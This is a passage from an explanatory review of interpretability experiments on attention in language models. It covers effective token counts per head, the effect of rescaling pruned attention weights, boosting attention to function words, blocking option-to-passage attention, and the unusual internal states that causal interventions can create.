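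The required number grew by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6 across the three models and both sources while the context grew eightfold. A number that is partly fixed can grow steadily while its share of the context falls. For Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia, the four estimates were 10, 18, 34 and 66, which is exactly 2 plus one for every 32 tokens of context. The fixed 2 is a fifth of the estimate at 256 tokens but 3% at 2,048. If this pattern continued, the required number's share of the context would level off at about 3.1%.

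At the 1% tolerance, the same model's share on Wikipedia rose from 9.4% to 11.8%. Whether the share falls therefore depends on the extra loss the researchers allow, and four lengths are too few to establish a general rule.

Some of the growth may occur because longer texts contain more useful information. With more context, the unaltered models' loss on the final tokens fell by about 0.3 nats per token. The lower loss also makes a 5% tolerance stricter, but this explains little of the growth. With the same absolute tolerance at every length, Llama-3-8B's estimate still rose from 10 to 54 on web pages.

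### When the needed fact stays the same

Mudarisov and colleagues separated useful information from clutter by using questions that need a single fact, such as where a person is, and surrounding that fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. The models chose among six possible answers. The log-probability of the correct answer, calculated over those six, could fall by an average of 0.10 nats.

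| Background | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| About 1,000 tokens | 16 | 128 | 256 | 64 |
| About 2,000 tokens | 32 | 256 | over 256 | 256 |
| About 4,000 tokens | 64 | 316 | 760 | over 256 |

The required number rose sharply in three of the models, although the needed fact had not changed. One reason is competition. Suppose that a head needs *K* particular tokens from a context of *L*, and that each of the other tokens has a probability *p* of outranking the lowest-ranked needed token. On average, the head must keep

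$$K + (L - K)\,p$$

tokens to include all the needed ones. With 5 needed tokens in a context of 100 and *p* = 0.4, this is 43. With 4,000 tokens and *p* = 0.2, it is 804. Each competitor is now only half as likely to outrank the fact, but there are 42 times as many competitors.

The models' attention weights changed in much the same way. As the background grew from nothing to 4,000 tokens, the number of competing tokens rose about 110-fold, while the average probability that one of them outranked a token of the fact fell from about 0.45 to about 0.2. As a result, about 50 times as many tokens ranked above the fact, and the fact's share of the attention weight fell to 44% of its original value.

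Competition does not fully explain these results. The fact moved down the ranking in Qwen-2.5-7B about as much as in the other models, but Qwen's required number only doubled. With more background, the models' accuracy also fell by 10 to 23 percentage points, from starting values between 63% and 71%. A small required number with a lot of background may therefore mean only that the model has little accuracy left to preserve.

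Selecting tokens by attention weight still worked better than a simple rule based on position. With 4,000 tokens of background, Qwen-2.5-7B stayed within the tolerance when each head kept the 64 tokens with the highest weights, but not when each head kept the first token and the 255 most recent ones.

### Why rescaling reduces the number

Setting small attention weights to zero removes tokens from the head's output and also shrinks that output, because the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. For example, suppose that every token in a context has the same value vector and the same weight, and that the model works only if the output vector is at least 80% as long as the original. The head must then keep 800 of 1,000 tokens, or 8,000 of 10,000, even though any single token contains all the information. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, one token is enough.

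Value vectors are not all identical in real models, so the effect of rescaling depends on how similar the discarded ones are to the rest. If the kept tokens hold a share *M* of the weight, their weighted average value is $\mu_S$ and the discarded tokens' weighted average is $\mu_T$, the errors in the head's output are

$$\text{without rescaling: } (1 - M)\,\mu_T, \qquad \text{with rescaling: } (1 - M)(\mu_T - \mu_S)$$

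Suppose each value vector has a single entry, and the kept tokens hold 80% of the attention weight and have an average value of 1. If the discarded tokens average 0.9, the full output is 0.98. The output is 0.80 without rescaling, an error of 0.18, and 1.00 with rescaling, an error of 0.02. If the discarded tokens average −1 instead, the full output is 0.60, and rescaling doubles the error from 0.2 to 0.4.

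Rescaling usually helped in Mudarisov and colleagues' tests:

| Model | Web pages, 5% tolerance, not rescaled | Web pages, rescaled | One needed fact, no background to 4,000 tokens, not rescaled | One needed fact, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 32 to 64 | 16 to 16 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 64 to 760 | 32 to 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 8 to over 256 | 8 to 16 |

Gemma-7B apparently needs 226 tokens per head if the remaining weights are left unchanged, but only 7 if they are rescaled. Most of the difference must come from preserving the size of each head's output, since removing the tokens outside the top 7 does little harm once that size is restored. Rescaling also removed most of the growth in the estimate as background text was added in this test, although with a looser tolerance of 0.20 nats Gemma-7B's rescaled estimate still rose from 8 to 32.

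A large effective set size is therefore weak evidence that a model draws on a lot of different information. The rescaled figure is probably closer to the number of tokens whose content matters, but rescaling also changes the output. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by contribution length, rescaling raised Mistral-7B's estimate at the 10% tolerance from 9 to 11.

### Raising attention to function words

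If attention to certain words helps a model use its context, raising that attention should improve its performance. Dangal and Shakya tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which other researchers had proposed as anchors for the surrounding text. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant raised average attention to function words five tokens back by 16% to 24%.

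The results varied by model:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, with almost no net effect.
- LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. They also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. This comparison is imperfect because they inserted the random words at random positions instead of at clause boundaries. A new comma adds a vector that the model computes from the preceding text, whereas extra attention only increases the weight of an existing vector.

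The lack of improvement is also limited evidence about attention in general. The models all had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The rise was small, about a fifth, and they applied it to every function word, whether or not the word was useful.

They also examined whether attention decay, the fall in average attention with distance, predicts how well models find information. Each test gave a model four facts about people with invented names. The model passed if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

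| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens back | Passed, fact 10 tokens back | Passed, fact 80 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

OPT's attention decays more slowly than LLaMA's and OPT retrieves better, as expected if slower decay helps retrieval. GPT-2 comes last on both measures, which also fits. Dangal and Shakya say instead that OPT's advantage over LLaMA contradicts what attention decay would predict. Three models are too few to show a relationship either way.

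A comparison within each model supports their conclusion better. As the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, average attention at that distance fell steeply, but retrieval improved in both LLaMA and OPT. Retrieval may have improved partly because the facts were also farther apart, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. The average can also hide a few heads that find the right name.

### Blocking attention to the context

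Cutting off attention completely can have a much larger effect. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models answered 69.3% of questions correctly when the passage came before the question and options, but only 54.5% when it came after them. In the second order, the attention mask prevents the options from attending to the passage.

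To test this explanation, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but stopped the option tokens from attending to it by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity. They blocked no other attention, so the final position, where the model produces its answer, could still attend to the passage.

| Accuracy on four sets of questions | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE-M | RACE-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
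| Passage first | 39.1% | 94.2% | 74.3% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options cannot attend to it | 30.5% | 60.9% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 32.9% | 86.9% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 54.5% |

Blocking this one route cut average accuracy by 26.8 percentage points. Ok and Lee also did the reverse. They ran both prompt orders and copied the vectors at the option tokens, in the middle and later layers, from the run with the passage first into the run with the passage last. This raised accuracy with the passage last from 54.5% to 60.5%. Attention evidently moves information the model needs from the passage into the option vectors.

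Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the right attention weights can also be enough to produce an ability. They used Pythia, a set of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. For tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, they compared the first copy that succeeded with the copy just before it. Replacing the attention weights of 16 heads in the earlier copy with those from the later copy recovered most of the difference in performance. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effect on the task, so the result does not show that a typical head matters this much.

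As the model learned to use its context in the number task, the attention of two of the important heads narrowed from nearly uniform to the previous token and the token to copy. In a separate experiment with an artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues raised attention to the correct positions during training, and the model learned the task almost at once. Dangal and Shakya also raised attention scores, but in models that had already finished training and at positions that were not necessarily relevant.

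### States that a model never meets

Changing attention, like deleting words, can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that a model's vectors always lie within a circle of radius 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both do, but taking the first entry of (1, 0) and the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

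They found such unusual states with three common methods of intervention. They consider an unusual vector harmless for many purposes if its difference from normal vectors has no effect on later layers, and harmful if it activates a part of the network that normally stays inactive. The intervention may then produce the expected result for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes this problem testable by giving a trained model extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts. Researchers can then check whether methods for detecting misleading interventions find the ones that activate these pathways.

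Some interventions on attention depart further from normal operation than others. Serrano and Smith's rescaled weights still sum to 1, while Mudarisov and colleagues' unscaled weights sum to less than 1 in every head that loses tokens, which a softmax never produces. Gemma-7B's drop from 226 tokens to 7 after rescaling suggests that much of the damage came from weights that no longer summed to 1. Hassid and colleagues' constant weights sum to 1 but do not depend on the input words, so a head may mix in tokens it would normally avoid.

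An intervention that does little harm is usually easier to interpret than one that does a lot. If a model still works well with constant attention, or with each head attending to only a few tokens, it did not need much of what the intervention removed, although another part of the network may have compensated. A large drop in performance may overstate how much the model relied on the missing information.

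Ok and Lee's results suggest how large the overstatement can be. When the passage comes last, the options cannot attend to it, and accuracy is 54.5%. When the same passage comes first and the researchers block the options from attending to it, accuracy is 12 percentage points lower, even though the question tokens can attend to the passage, which they cannot do when it comes last. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which probably comes from the unfamiliar state that blocking creates.

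Ok and Lee also tried changing only the prompt. They put the options before the passage and repeated them after it, so that the second copy could attend to the passage normally. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points, to 62.8%. This gain is smaller than the 26.8-point drop from blocking attention, but it is better evidence that the options need access to the passage, because the model processes the longer prompt in its usual way.
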